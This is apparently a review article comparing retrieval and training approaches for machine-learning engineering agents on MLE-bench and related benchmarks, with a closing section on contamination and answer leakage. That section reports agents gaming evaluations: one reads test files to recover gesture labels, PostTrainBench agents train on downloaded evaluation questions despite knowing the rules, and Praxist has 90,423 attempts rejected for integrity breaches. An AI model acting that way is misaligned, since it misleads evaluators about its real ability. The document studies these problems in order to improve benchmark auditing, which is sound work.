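In the MLExpert harness, with 12 hours per competition, the base model won medals in 37.9 percent of the Lite competitions. General coding demonstrations raised this to 47.0 percent, machine-learning demonstrations to 62.1 percent, and practice with a reward for each experiment to 72.7 percent. Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard errors between 1.5 and 5.5 points. The gold-medal rate rose from 22.7 to 50.0 percent. The final medal rate of 72.7 percent equals that of some much larger models (see the next section).

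The design of the reward mattered. Two standard methods that reward only complete runs started from the same 62.1 percent and ended at 56.1 and 60.6 percent. Given the standard errors, these drops may be noise, but neither method showed any sign of improvement.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding harness, MLExpert had a medal rate of 69.7 percent, compared with 42.4 percent for the base model. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on the tools MLExpert trained with.

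### Transfer beyond Kaggle

In NatureBench, an agent gets the data and four hours to match or beat a result from a published scientific paper. Each task is measured by the relative gap between the agent's score and the paper's, with the sign chosen so that positive is better. An agent matches the paper if the gap is at least 0 and surpasses it if the gap is more than 0.1, an improvement of over 10 percent. On the ten tasks of NatureBench Lite, MLExpert matched seven papers and surpassed five, while the base model matched four and surpassed none.

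That is a large change, but it comes from one run on ten tasks, and the model had already practised this type of problem. More than a third of the recorded runs in MLExpert's second stage of demonstrations were on scientific tasks, which Du and colleagues built by following NatureBench's method with different papers. The result shows that the model can handle new papers, but it is weaker evidence that skill gained on Kaggle carries over to science.

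A second test used 12 tasks from MLS-Bench-Lite, in which the agent improves one component of a fixed research program, such as the rule for choosing a robot's training loss. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.322 with the base model to 0.425 with MLExpert. MLExpert scored higher on ten tasks, tied on one and scored lower on one. Four tasks account for 87 percent of the total gain. On causal discovery (inferring from data which variables influence which), the base model scored 0 and MLExpert scored 0.371. On several other tasks, their scores were almost equal.

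The test furthest from Kaggle involves no model training. The agent writes a small program that calls a weak language model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per problem to solve questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The program may ask for several answers, have them checked or take a vote. The agent developed its program on the 2025 questions, and Du and colleagues tested it on questions from 2023, 2024 and 2026. A single call got 20.0 percent right, and a simple vote among five answers got 24.8 percent. The base model's program got 23.3 percent with 5.7 calls per problem, and MLExpert's got 43.7 percent with 8.4. The extra calls do not fully explain the difference, because the version of MLExpert that had learned only from demonstrations reached 38.1 percent with 3.5 calls.

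### Experimental skill, Kaggle habits or the teacher's knowledge

A model that wins more medals after training may have become better at running experiments. It may also have learned practices that suit Kaggle, or acquired its teacher model's existing knowledge of which methods work.

Much of MLExpert's improvement seems to come from its teacher's demonstrations, which account for 24 of the 35 points it gained on the Lite competitions and 15 of the 20 it gained on the mathematics questions. Most of the machine-learning demonstrations came from GLM-5.2, whose successor, GLM-5.3, also scores 72.7 percent in the MLExpert harness. However, only some of the points gained from demonstrations can reflect expert knowledge of machine learning, because the first nine on the Lite set came from general coding work.

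Imitation can also fail badly. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen3-30B imitate runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet on their 60 seed tasks, then tested it on MLE-Dojo in a harness it had not seen. Its share of valid submissions fell from 71 to 18 percent. It had apparently learned the format of one harness's conversations along with any knowledge in them. MLExpert kept more than three quarters of its gain in Claude Code, perhaps because its demonstrations were more varied.

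Gains from practice without a teacher are better evidence of experimental skill. SandMLE's models improved on real competitions after training on invented ones, where remembering a famous Kaggle solution would have helped little. In its last training stage, MLExpert learned only from its own experiments, and its score rose by 11 points on the Lite set and almost 6 on the mathematics questions. In a competition on identifying birds from recordings, the version trained only on demonstrations and the final version started with similarly poor programs. The demonstration-only version improved from 0.60 to 0.88, while the final version improved from 0.58 to 0.964.

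Skill and knowledge are hard to separate even in that example, which Du and colleagues chose as representative. MLExpert improved by moving from hand-made audio features to networks already trained on other sounds, then by averaging several saved versions of its model. Trying these ideas in turn and keeping what works is good experimental practice, but a model could learn from old competitions that they are worth trying.

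Kaggle habits probably explain part of the Lite result too, because MLExpert was trained to win medals on past competitions and Lite measures the same thing. Removing the overlapping tasks kept the test competitions out of this training, but the base model's earlier training data may have included material about them. The mathematics result is hard to explain by Kaggle habits alone, so at least some of the skill is more general. It is still unknown how much of the NatureBench gain came from the Kaggle tasks, because the ablations remove whole stages of training and never the scientific tasks alone.

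## Which approach does better when conditions are equal

No one has yet compared retrieval with learning from experiments while holding everything else fixed. The most careful study so far compared harnesses. It found that letting a strong backbone model run its own code helps a lot, but that the other components developers usually add bring no measurable improvement.

### Why leaderboard rank cannot settle the matter

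The public MLE-bench leaderboard ranks systems by medal rate, but its entries differ in almost every other respect. The table shows a few entries as of March 2026. MARS+ is a later version of MARS, PiEvolve is from the company Fractal, and R&D-Agent is from Microsoft.

| Entry | Backbone model | Hours | Graphics processors | Outside knowledge | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | two H100s | yes | 62.7% |
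| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | one H200 | yes | 61.3% |
| PiEvolve | mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | one H100 | no | 61.3% |
| PiEvolve | mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | one H100 | no | 52.0% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | one V100 | yes | 35.1% |
| Neo | undisclosed | 36 | one A100 | unknown | 34.2% |

PiEvolve's two entries used the same models and hardware, and 12 extra hours raised the medal rate by 9 points. MARS+ had twice as much time as MLEvolve and two processors instead of one, but it leads by only 1.4 points.

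The backbone model matters at least as much. R&D-Agent won medals in 22.4 percent of competitions with o1-preview, 30.2 percent with a mix of o3 and GPT-4.1, and 35.1 percent with GPT-5, although the GPT-5 run had half as much time. This comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect, because Microsoft may also have improved the harness in the four months between the first entry and the last. Most entries are also based on about three runs.

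Newer results are higher. *ScienceFlow*, from Huawei, reports a medal rate of 70.2 percent on all 75 competitions in 24 hours, and a system called Praxist has reached 80.0 percent. (Another system, Disarray, reached 77.8 percent, but its developers said that it used feedback from the test set.)

Such figures can change a great deal when another team runs the system. When Brilliantov and colleagues ran ScienceFlow on 30 of the competitions, it won medals in 24.4 percent with the open model GLM 5.2 and 34.4 percent with DeepSeek V4 Flash. These 30 tasks are harder than average, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A medal rate of 70.2 percent leaves about 22 of the 75 competitions without a medal. Even if all 22 were among the 30, ScienceFlow should have won medals in about a quarter of the 30, which is roughly its result with GLM 5.2. If fewer were, some of the gap must come from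 the backbone model, the hardware, the settings or chance.

### Hybrids and remembered solutions

Many of the systems on the leaderboard are also hybrids, so their ranks are weak evidence about either approach. MLEvolve, from the developers of AutoMLGen, starts with a prepared knowledge base that recommends models for different kinds of task. It then runs a solution search, often called a graph search because it can merge ideas from several branches. It also keeps a searchable memory of its attempts during the run. We can't tell from its medal rate how much each part contributed. Frontis-MA1's developers trained a model to write and revise programs, then used it for the revision steps in an evolutionary search.

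A backbone model's memory makes the distinction even less clear. An agent with no web access can still use a trick from a Kaggle forum if the trick was in the model's training data. For example, in a competition on diabetic eye disease, Brilliantov and colleagues' agent used *pseudo-labelling*, which treats a model's own predictions on unlabelled data as extra training labels. It did this with two different backbone models, and none of the other agents they analysed on that task used the same version of the trick. They call this independent rediscovery, but pseudo-labelling is a common Kaggle technique that probably appeared many times in both models' training data.

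The agent does not appear to have copied code. Brilliantov and colleagues compared its programs with 1,350 public solutions, making 924,750 pairs. They looked for pairs whose total overlap and longest matching passage were both greater than in 95 percent of pairs of human solutions, and found none. Like the earlier plagiarism checks, this one could miss copied ideas.

They also argue that a model which had memorised a solution could write it out in one reply, yet agents did much better when they could run code. This is only partly convincing, because a model might remember which network won a contest and still need several attempts to get it working.

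A winning idea recalled from a model's memory helps an agent in the same way as one found through retrieval. Researchers can switch off a search tool, list what it returned and remove pages about the target competition, but they can't do any of this with a model's memory. It therefore seems best to count memory as part of the backbone model and give every agent the same one. Turning off web access then measures how much retrieval adds to what the model already remembers, which may be much less than the total value of outside knowledge.

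### Chat window or coding environment

The study that Brilliantov and colleagues at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL released in October 2026 matched conditions in this way. Every run had one A100 graphics processor and 12 processor cores, and each comparison used one backbone model and one time limit. Most tests used GLM 5.2 as the backbone. Of the 30 tasks, five came from the low tier of MLE-bench, 21 from the medium tier and four from the high tier. The early tests used 29 tasks in their original form. For the later comparison with other harnesses, the researchers repaired four tasks with known faults.

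The first comparison was between two ways of using a model for up to six hours. In the *chat* version, the model received the task description and a summary of the data, and had to reply with a complete program. The harness ran the program and, if it failed, sent back the error for another attempt. In the *coding environment*, the model could open files, run small tests and debug before it started one full training run. Each version submitted one set of predictions.

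This change had the largest effect in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, the two strongest models tested, did much better in the coding environment, and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B also gained. The preview releases of DeepSeek's V4 models did about equally well in both versions, while the final releases, which had more training as coding agents, did better in the coding environment. The ability to use the tools may therefore matter more than model size.

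The result favours learning from one's own experiments, in a broad sense of learning. A model in the coding environment learns from every file it opens and every test it runs, while the chat version learns only from error messages. But because the two versions differ in several ways at once, the study does not separate the possible benefits of looking at the data, quick test runs and easier debugging.

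### Four search rules and one long session

The next test lasted 24 hours, long enough for a series of these sessions. In three versions, each new session built on an earlier program and its notes. *Chain* always continued from the latest program, *greedy* continued from the one with the best validation score, and *UCB1* chose a program using an upper-confidence-bound rule similar to AIRA-dojo's. In a fourth version, the sessions were independent, and the agent submitted the program with the best validation score.

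Brilliantov and colleagues compared these with Malena, a single session that lasted the full 24 hours. Its minimal harness lets the model register submissions, check the remaining time and hardware, and run jobs in the background. If the model stops early, the harness sends it the remaining time and a request to continue.

The table shows percentile ranks and, in the last column, how many points higher Malena's medal rate was. The ranges are 95 percent intervals.

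| Method | Submitted program | Best program | Selection gap | Malena's lead in medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 69.3 (66.7 to 71.8) | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.2) | – |
| UCB1 | 66.9 (64.3 to 69.4) | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5 to 5.4) | 6.6 (0.4 to 12.9) |
| Greedy | 66.2 (63.4 to 68.7) | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0 to 5.1) | 6.6 (0.5 to 12.8) |
| Chain | 64.7 (62.0 to 67.4) | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4 to 2.9) | 7.7 (1.1 to 14.8) |
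| Independent sessions | 64.2 (61.2 to 67.1) | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3 to 9.6) | 11.9 (5.6 to 18.6) |

None of the four search rules was significantly better than any other. The largest difference, between UCB1 and independent sessions, was 2.7 percentile points, with an interval from −1.4 to 6.6. Toledo and colleagues likewise found that tree search added little to a greedy policy.

Malena won medals in 59.4 percent of attempts, more than any of the four. Its lead over the independent sessions came almost entirely from making better choices about which program to submit. The two methods' best programs were about equally good (71.2 and 71.0), but the independent sessions often didn't submit their best one. Chain chose almost as well as Malena, but its programs were worse.

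If Malena chooses well because it keeps the same validation code throughout, a shared validation split should help independent sessions too. In a 12-hour test, Brilliantov and colleagues started every session from a simple baseline program with a fixed split. The selection gap fell from 5.4 to 2.0 points, but the submitted program was no better than before because the best program also fell, from the 68th percentile to the 63rd. The best program may have got worse because every session started from the same place.

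They also tried a hidden validation set, similar to the one that added 15 percentile points to AIRA2 after a day, but it made no clear difference (61.6 with it and 62.6 without). GLM 5.2 may make fewer scoring mistakes for a hidden set to catch, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

Malena's logs show that the model searches for solutions itself. In a competition on recognising individual whales by their tails, it settled on a design within the first 17 of 80 recorded versions. The program turned each photograph into a vector, found the most similar known whales and classified the animal as new or known. Malena spent the rest of the day improving parts of this design by trying other networks and larger images and adjusting the threshold for classifying a whale as new. It could reuse its data loading code and trained models each time.

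### Extra tools, notes and agents

Brilliantov and colleagues did not test web search or a knowledge base of past solutions. The closest tool they tested searches Hugging Face, a public library of trained models. In six-hour sessions with GLM 5.2, the tool raised the average percentile rank from 55.2 to 57.1, a barely significant increase. The medal rate rose by 2.0 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 5.4. A preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro did not improve with the tool.

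They also gave Malena eight written guides on subjects such as building a quick baseline and noticing when progress has stalled. On 14 harder tasks, the average percentile rank was 58.1 with the guides and 58.8 without them. This result is compatible with the large gains that Jin and colleagues measured with notes on past competitions, because those notes recorded what had decided particular contests, whereas the guides held general advice that a strong model has probably already learned.

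Some additions lowered performance. Automatic reminders of the elapsed time reduced the medal rate by 10.6 points (interval 3.7 to 17.9), possibly because they interrupted the model's work.

Several agents did no better than one. On the 14 harder tasks, with 24 hours per run, a single Malena session won medals in 55.7 percent of attempts. The rate was 45.2 percent when the harness encouraged the model to delegate work to subagents, 52.4 percent with three parallel sessions, and 33.3 percent when those three sessions could also message each other. Only the last difference is statistically significant.

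The three sessions shared one graphics processor, so they had no more computing power than the single session. AIRA2 gave each worker its own processor, and eight workers did much better than one. The two results are compatible, because adding hardware can help even if dividing the same hardware among more agents does not.

### Published harnesses on the same models

To test whether this held for complete systems, Brilliantov and colleagues ran four published harnesses on the 30 tasks for 24 hours each. Two of them, MLEvolve and ScienceFlow, appeared above. The other two are AiScientist, in which a lead agent records its work in log files and can call on subagents, and Arbor, which keeps a tree of ideas and has separate agents test them. Including Malena, the researchers tested 17 combinations of harness and backbone model. Four of these used Malena, leaving 13 comparisons. The table gives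 medal rates.

| Backbone model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

Malena's medal rate was significantly higher in seven of the 13 comparisons, and the other six showed no significant difference. By percentile rank, Malena was significantly ahead in nine and behind in one. In that one, which used the weakest model, Gemma 4 31B, MLEvolve finished 10.5 percentile points higher (interval 6.4 to 14.7). A weak model apparently still benefits from a program that chooses its next step. Gemma's shorter context window may also have hurt its performance in a session lasting all day.

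With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor's medal rate was 5.6 points higher than Malena's, with an interval from 2.2 points lower to 13.3 points higher. That interval is too wide to show which agent is better or that they are equal, and it is consistent with a useful gain from Arbor's design.

Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that the backbone model is the main driver of performance. The table supports the narrower conclusion that developers don't need an elaborate harness to do well with a strong model. Harness choice still made a large difference with GLM 5.2, where the medal rate ranged from 24.4 to 62.5 percent, although with Kimi K3 the range was only 10 percentage points.

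Part of that spread may reflect how well each system suited the model. Because Malena is the researchers' own system, they tried to treat the others fairly by fixing bugs that stopped two of them from working with GLM 5.2 and by testing alternative settings. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on its maximum reasoning setting, MLEvolve won no medals on a sample of ten tasks. On the medium setting, which the main comparison uses, it won medals in 25 percent of attempts, because shorter reasoning left time to try 63 programs per run instead of 19. Other systems may also have settings that would greatly improve their results but that nobody has found.

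The comparison equalised time and hardware but not spending on the model. With GLM 5.2, model use cost about $12 per run for Malena and about $2 for AiScientist. Malena costs more because it sends its whole history back to the model at every step. The graphics processor costs more than the model use in either case, at $24 to $85 a day.

Malena's advantage was less clear on 40 tasks from NatureBench, where agents had eight hours and could check their scores any number of times. With GLM 5.2, Malena beat the published result on 21.7 percent of tasks, compared with 17.5 percent for AiScientist and 10.8 percent for MLEvolve. With Kimi K3, Malena and AiScientist were almost level at 26.7 and 27.1 percent, and MLEvolve reached 11.7 percent.

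### Praxist's higher score

Praxist is the main evidence on the other side, because it has an elaborate harness and the highest score. Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, report that it won medals in 60 of the 75 MLE-bench competitions (80.0 percent), while Claude Code won medals in 55 (73.3 percent). Praxist also won more golds, 49 to Claude Code's 34, and its recorded spending on the model was $3,054, about a twelfth of Claude Code's $38,370.

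Praxist is a learning-based agent that keeps an unusually careful record of its experiments. It runs 12 agents in parallel, each with its own assignment, for several rounds called generations. After each round, the system turns the results into written findings, marks how well tested each one is, and uses them to plan the next round. In the toxic-comment competition, for example, averaging two language models scored 0.98679, and adding a third raised this to 0.98723. Adding a weaker network lowered the score to 0.98711, which the system recorded as a negative finding. A different fourth model then raised the score to 0.98749.

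Praxist ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the Praxist harness from that of the model. The difference in cost is just as hard to interpret, because Claude Code might also have been far cheaper on DeepSeek. Praxist processed about 117 billion tokens, and 95 percent of them were repeated input, for which DeepSeek charges 1 or 2 percent of its normal price.

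Praxist's five-medal lead over Claude Code is also less secure than it looks. Li and colleagues ran each system through the benchmark only once. After a screen for serious cheating, five of Claude Code's tasks had no accepted score, and these counted as failures. If Praxist won medals on all five, the two systems tied on the other 70 tasks, with 55 medals each. On those 70 tasks, Claude Code had the better score on 36 and Praxist on 33, with one tie.

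Praxist's own results also needed correction. Li and colleagues rejected 90,423 of its attempts for breaking integrity rules. On nine tasks the best attempt was built on work that broke the rules, so they discarded that whole line of programs and substituted a clean submission. The replacements won gold on five of these tasks, silver on two and nothing on the other two, which lowered the medal result on four of the nine. The corrections probably make the 80.0 percent more trustworthy than an unaudited figure would be.

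A more serious problem is how Li and colleagues chose the submissions. For each task, they report the highest-scoring official attempt that passed the checks. "Highest-scoring" appears to refer to the official grader's score, in which case the result has no selection gap. In the experiments by Toledo and colleagues, choosing the final program by test score added 9 points or more, which is larger than Praxist's lead of 6.7.

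Praxist and Claude Code could each run up to eight experiments at once on H100 processors, so Praxist's 80.0 percent isn't comparable with results from a single processor. To learn what the harness adds, someone would have to run Claude Code on DeepSeek V4 Pro and let both systems choose their own final submissions.

### The missing comparison of retrieval and training

None of this shows whether an agent gains more from looking things up or from training on its own experiments. The best evidence on each comes from separate studies, one on notes by Jin and colleagues and one on training by MLExpert's developers. The studies used different backbone models, tasks and measures, so their gains cannot be compared.

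A direct test would take one open-weight model and run it in four versions:

| | No notes | Notes on past competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | A | B |
| Weights trained on past competitions | C | D |

All four would run in the same simple harness, with the same hardware and time. The notes and the training tasks should come from the same past competitions, since otherwise one method might win only because its material was more relevant. The test competitions should be ones that ended after the backbone model's training data was collected, and the source material should exclude earlier editions of the same contests, to limit what the model could have memorized about them.

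If each letter stands for a version's average score, the gain from retrieval is B − A and the gain from training is C − A. The test would also show whether the two work well together, through the quantity

D − B − C + A.

Suppose A scores 40, B 50, C 52 and D 54. The result is −8, which means notes and training mostly supply the same knowledge. If D scored 66 instead, the result would be +4, and training would have made the agent better at using notes.

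Three more versions would rule out other explanations. One would read equally long notes on irrelevant subjects, because the agents Jin and colleagues tested worked longer when they had notes. Another would train for just as long on ordinary programming, because that kind of training accounted for the first nine points of MLExpert's improvement. The last would keep the original weights and read lessons drawn from the practice runs that trained version C. Comparing it with C would show whether experience is more useful in the prompt or in the weights. Comparing it with B would show whether the agent learns more from its own experience or from that of human winners.

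The test would need many runs. When Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena with other harnesses on GLM 5.2, three or four runs per task left an uncertainty of about 6 points either way in the medal rate. Twenty runs per task would reduce this to about 3, but testing the four main versions on 30 tasks would then take 2,400 runs of 24 hours each. At the prices given above, the hardware alone would cost between $58,000 and $204,000. Repeating runs makes the result more precise only for those 30 tasks, so adding tasks would be a better way to learn whether it holds for other kinds of problem.

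A fair comparison should also count what each method costs before the first task. If preparation costs *F* and each task costs *c*, *n* tasks cost *F* + *nc* in total. Suppose writing the notes costs $1,000 and training costs $50,000, but reading the notes adds $5 to every task. Training would become cheaper only after 9,800 tasks, so a company with a handful of datasets might sensibly choose retrieval even if training gave slightly better results.

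## How answers leak into a competition score

A medal in MLE-bench means less if the agent had help it would not have on a new problem. The backbone model may have been trained on text about the competition, or even on the competition's data, which is called *contamination*. An agent can also get such help while it works, which Jin and colleagues call *leakage*. It may find the winning solution online, read test labels in a file that should not be there, or use test scores to guide its next attempt. Researchers can't detect any of this from the final score, so they have to check for each kind of help separately.

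### What the backbone model remembers

Most of MLE-bench's test sets come from training data that Kaggle had already made public, so a model could have seen the test labels. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave the base version of GPT-4 the first few rows of Kaggle's Titanic dataset, and it reproduced several more. They also tried to test Gemini 1.5 Pro, but gave up because Google's service kept blocking the model's output as "recitation", meaning text too close to its training data. Standard code may also trigger such a filter, so the blocking is weaker evidence than the Titanic rows.

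Copied labels and copied code are fairly easy to catch. MLE-bench has one tool that uses GPT-4o to check an agent's logs for rule-breaking, and another that compares the agent's code with 50 top notebooks from the competition. These tools would probably miss a strategy that an agent remembered but implemented with new code, so Chan and colleagues also ran two experiments on GPT-4o in 2024.

In the first, they measured how familiar the model was with each competition. For a document of *n* tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, they defined familiarity as the average probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to each token after reading the ones before it:

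*F* = (1/*n*) Σ *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁).

Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they saw in training, so Chan and colleagues used these probabilities to estimate how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition. They took the mean probability it gave each token in a document, then averaged this over the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are typically the winners' own accounts of their solutions. They compared this familiarity with GPT-4o's score in AIDE, scaled from the sample submission's score to the gold-medal threshold. GPT-4o did not score higher on the competitions it was more familiar with.

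This comparison would have revealed a strong, simple link between memory and success, but it could have missed a weaker one because it compares different competitions. If the most discussed competitions are also the hardest to win, their difficulty could cancel out the advantage of knowing them.

The second experiment avoids that problem by comparing each competition with itself. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any unnecessary text. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5 percent of competitions with the original descriptions (standard error 0.6) and 8.4 percent with the rewritten ones (standard error 1.0). The standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 1.0²), or about 1.2 points, so the true loss from rewriting could be as high as 2.4 points, more than a quarter of the medals GPT-4o won.

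The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that GPT-4o did not win most of its medals by recognising a description and reciting the matching solution. GPT-4o could still have recognised a dataset by its column names, since only the descriptions changed. The result is also weak evidence about today's agents. GPT-4o often failed even to produce a valid submission, and a model gains nothing from remembering a winning design that it cannot get to run. A model that wins 60 percent of medals can use far more of what it remembers. Chan and colleagues do not guarantee that their result will hold for later models.

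A drop in score after rewriting can also mislead, because it may mean only that the new instructions were harder to follow. *ML2B* (2025), a benchmark with competition descriptions in 14 languages, reports that models failed on five of ten shared competitions when the descriptions were obfuscated, and did better with clear, structured ones.

### Newer tests for contamination

More recent evidence makes contamination harder to dismiss, though most of it comes from other kinds of benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks by showing each model a few examples and letting it continue. Some of the models wrote out test questions that were not in the prompt, complete with answer options and correct answers.

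The same paper cites audits in which an agent, in 23 percent of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements it had never received. Its predecessor never did this. When the auditors changed the task to contradict those requirements, the agent kept following them. Changing the task is a better test than rewriting its description, because memory and reasoning then lead to different answers. A Kaggle version might change the metric or the meaning of a column so that the well-known solution no longer works, then check whether the agent still uses it.

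A common shortcut for detecting contamination is to compare a model's results on material from before and after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data end. If the model does worse on newer material, it had probably seen some of the older material. If it does equally well on both, it may still have seen the older material. *Test of Time* (2025) examined 1,643 questions that language models had written from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models showed no decline after their cutoffs, although questions taken word for word from public sources could show one. The way researchers write the questions can therefore hide evidence of contamination, so equal results on old and new competitions don't reliably show that an agent is uncontaminated.

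Model developers could remove benchmark material before training, but they need more than a search for matching text. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia screened its training data and found mathematics problems from a benchmark translated into Chinese, some of them changed to ask for a different quantity. These share almost no wording with the originals. Nvidia also found practice tasks for agents that repeated task descriptions from Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that use a command line, with only the file paths and set-up instructions changed. Nvidia removed them, but its screening compares only problem statements, so it would miss a winner's write-up that never repeats the competition's description.

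For people who use a model but don't control its training, the practical remedy is to test it on competitions with little public material it could have memorized. Ten of the 35 competitions in *ML2B* are private. They have no public solution code or forums, but their public leaderboards still allow comparison with humans.

### Finding the winning solution while solving

MLE-bench instructs agents not to view solutions online, but a search engine can still return them. Jin and colleagues point out that neither MLE-STAR nor MARS is reported to exclude the competition it is working on from its web searches. The AutoMLGen and MLEvolve papers do not say whether their knowledge bases exclude the competitions used for testing.

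Evidence that an agent could have looked up the answer does not show that it did. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) records the two separately. An auditor first notes whether the agent had a search tool, whether its prompt contained something to search for, and whether anything blocked access to the answer. The auditor then needs proof from a particular run to confirm an incident.

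Agents do use answers that are available to them. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents had to improve small language models through further training. The agents typically showed that they understood the rules against contamination, but an automated review of their code found 23 possible violations by five agents. Most often, the agent had downloaded the benchmark's own evaluation questions and trained the model on them. Those questions were openly available, as winning Kaggle solutions are. Only one of the newly tested agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no violations.

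Excluding a competition by name isn't enough to prevent leaks, because entrants may reuse its winning code in a later edition with a different name, as happened with the AI Mathematical Olympiad. ML-Master 2.0's developers excluded competitions this way.

Memory carried from one task to the next can leak answers even if the agent never goes online. Suppose an agent keeps notes as it works through all 75 competitions and attempts a 2021 contest before the 2020 contest that inspired it. Its notes from the 2021 contest may contain ideas that originated in the 2020 one. Jin and colleagues accept that learning across tasks is legitimate, since human engineers do the same, but any contest that could have influenced another then has to come before it. Their held-out split applies this principle to outside notes.

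An agent with live web access can find winning solutions even if the competition's own pages are blocked, because winners also post them on GitHub and personal blogs, and other people copy them. A log of every page the agent opened would let outsiders check for solutions the block missed.

### A medal that nobody can explain

Even when some of an agent's code is available, it can be hard to tell where an idea came from. CobraAgent, AIRA2's closest competitor in the results above, won a medal in AI4Code, a competition to restore the order of shuffled cells in programming notebooks. BenMyoung submitted CobraAgent's scores to the MLE-bench leaderboard for the company Dalpha in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*. Another participant then went through 190 AI4Code results from other agents and found that the best was 0.836, below the bronze threshold of 0.853. CobraAgent had scored between 0.855 and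 0.861.

After Dalpha published some of the agent's code, the participant found six design features that also appear in the first-place solution from 2022. For example, both programs read a whole notebook as a single sequence and predict each cell's relative position as a number. The second-place team used a fundamentally different design. However, CobraAgent's published program used a newer network than the winner's.

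BenMyoung had already said that the agent used no web search and chose its submissions by internal cross-validation alone. The participant did not accuse Dalpha of anything improper, and suggested that a model could have reproduced the design from its training data. Some of the six features also follow from the task. For example, any careful engineer would notice that related notebooks must stay on the same side of a validation split. The published code is consistent with contamination, a prepared solution template or independent discovery. The participant asked for a record of how the agent arrived at its design, but Dalpha had no plans to release its logs.

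### Test labels in the wrong files

MLE-bench's maintainers list known problems in 11 of its 75 competitions. In four of those 11, a file or field supplied with the benchmark reveals the test labels.

| Competition | What gives the answer away | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising gestures on video | data files that list each gesture with its start and end | perfect score possible |
| Locating a smartphone by satellite | log files supplied with the test data | perfect score is trivial |
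| Outlining structures in kidney images | a data file for each test image | near-perfect score is trivial |
| Predicting which pizza requests succeed | a field for the name of the person who gave the pizza | perfect score is trivial |

A developer discovered the gesture fault after noticing a perfect score and reading the agent's logs. The agent had opened the test files, found the gesture names and sorted them by starting time, which gave the correct answer for every video without training a model. Mistakes like this are a risk when someone makes a new test set from old training data. Files that reveal a training example's label are harmless because the label is already public, but they reveal the answer once the example moves to the test set.

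An agent that exploited all four of these tasks and won nothing else would have a medal rate of 4/75, or 5.3 percent. If an agent's medal rate would otherwise be 60 percent, both on these four tasks and on the rest, exploiting the four raises its overall rate to 0.6 × 71/75 + 4/75, or 62.1 percent. That gain of about two points is small, but it is larger than MARS+'s lead over MLEvolve on the leaderboard.

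The other faults have mixed effects. In a competition on recognising spoken commands, the same speakers can appear in both the training and the test data, which probably makes the task easier than the original. The competition on pairs of atoms doesn't provide the structures of its test molecules, which makes it harder. Three more competitions, including the one on toxic comments, have leaderboards so crowded that the median score is almost the same as the top score. MLE-bench Lite is affected more than the full set because five of its 22 tasks are on the list, including the pizza competition.

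The maintainers know how to fix several of these faults but have postponed the repairs, because changing the tasks would invalidate the results already on the leaderboard. They plan to release all the fixes together in a second version, and have asked developers to keep including the faulty tasks until then. This keeps old and new entries comparable, but their scores still reflect the known errors. In October 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues still had to write their own repairs for the broken tasks they used. Until the second version is released, developers can report their results with and without the listed competitions, without any extra runs.

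### Test scores as a guide

An agent that never sees the test labels can still benefit from them if it receives scores based on them. MLE-bench's official format checker does not report the score, but developers run the benchmark on their own machines with the full grading program, so they can pass that program's output to the agent.

LoongFlow is an agent that evolves a population of programs. In February 2026, hundredwz (2026) submitted its code and a medal rate of 62.7 percent to the leaderboard in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. A commenter pointed out that LoongFlow graded every program on the test set and used the result to decide which to develop further. The commenter considered this equivalent to training on the test set, because the longer the agent ran, the more it learned about the hidden answers.

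The comparison with training overstates the case somewhat. Experiments by Bertran and colleagues showed that agents can use a large hidden dataset many times without fitting their programs closely to it. But an agent can benefit without overfitting, because choosing programs by their test scores removes the selection gap. Toledo and colleagues found that this alone raised the medal rate by 9 points or more.

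Even a yes-or-no signal can help a great deal. Suppose a harness checks after each program whether it would win a medal, stops the run at the first yes and submits that program. The agent then succeeds if any of its programs is good enough, and no longer has to know which one. Chan and colleagues measured something similar by giving agents several complete attempts. If an agent won a medal in *c* of *n* runs, the chance of at least one medal among *k* of those runs, picked at random, is

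1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With one medal in 16 runs, the chance is 6 percent for a single attempt and 50 percent for eight. Over all the competitions, o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9 percent with one attempt to 34.1 percent with eight. The programs within one run resemble each other more than separate runs do, so stopping at the first medal would probably help less than this, but it works in the same way.

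### The dispute over the leaderboard

The maintainers accepted LoongFlow's entry on 20 February 2026, noting that they did not require developers to publish their code or describe their methods in full. They also accepted Disarray, the system with 77.8 percent. By mid-March, the leaderboard had a "Known Leakage" column marking entries whose developers had said their agent used leaked test labels. Only LoongFlow and Disarray were marked.

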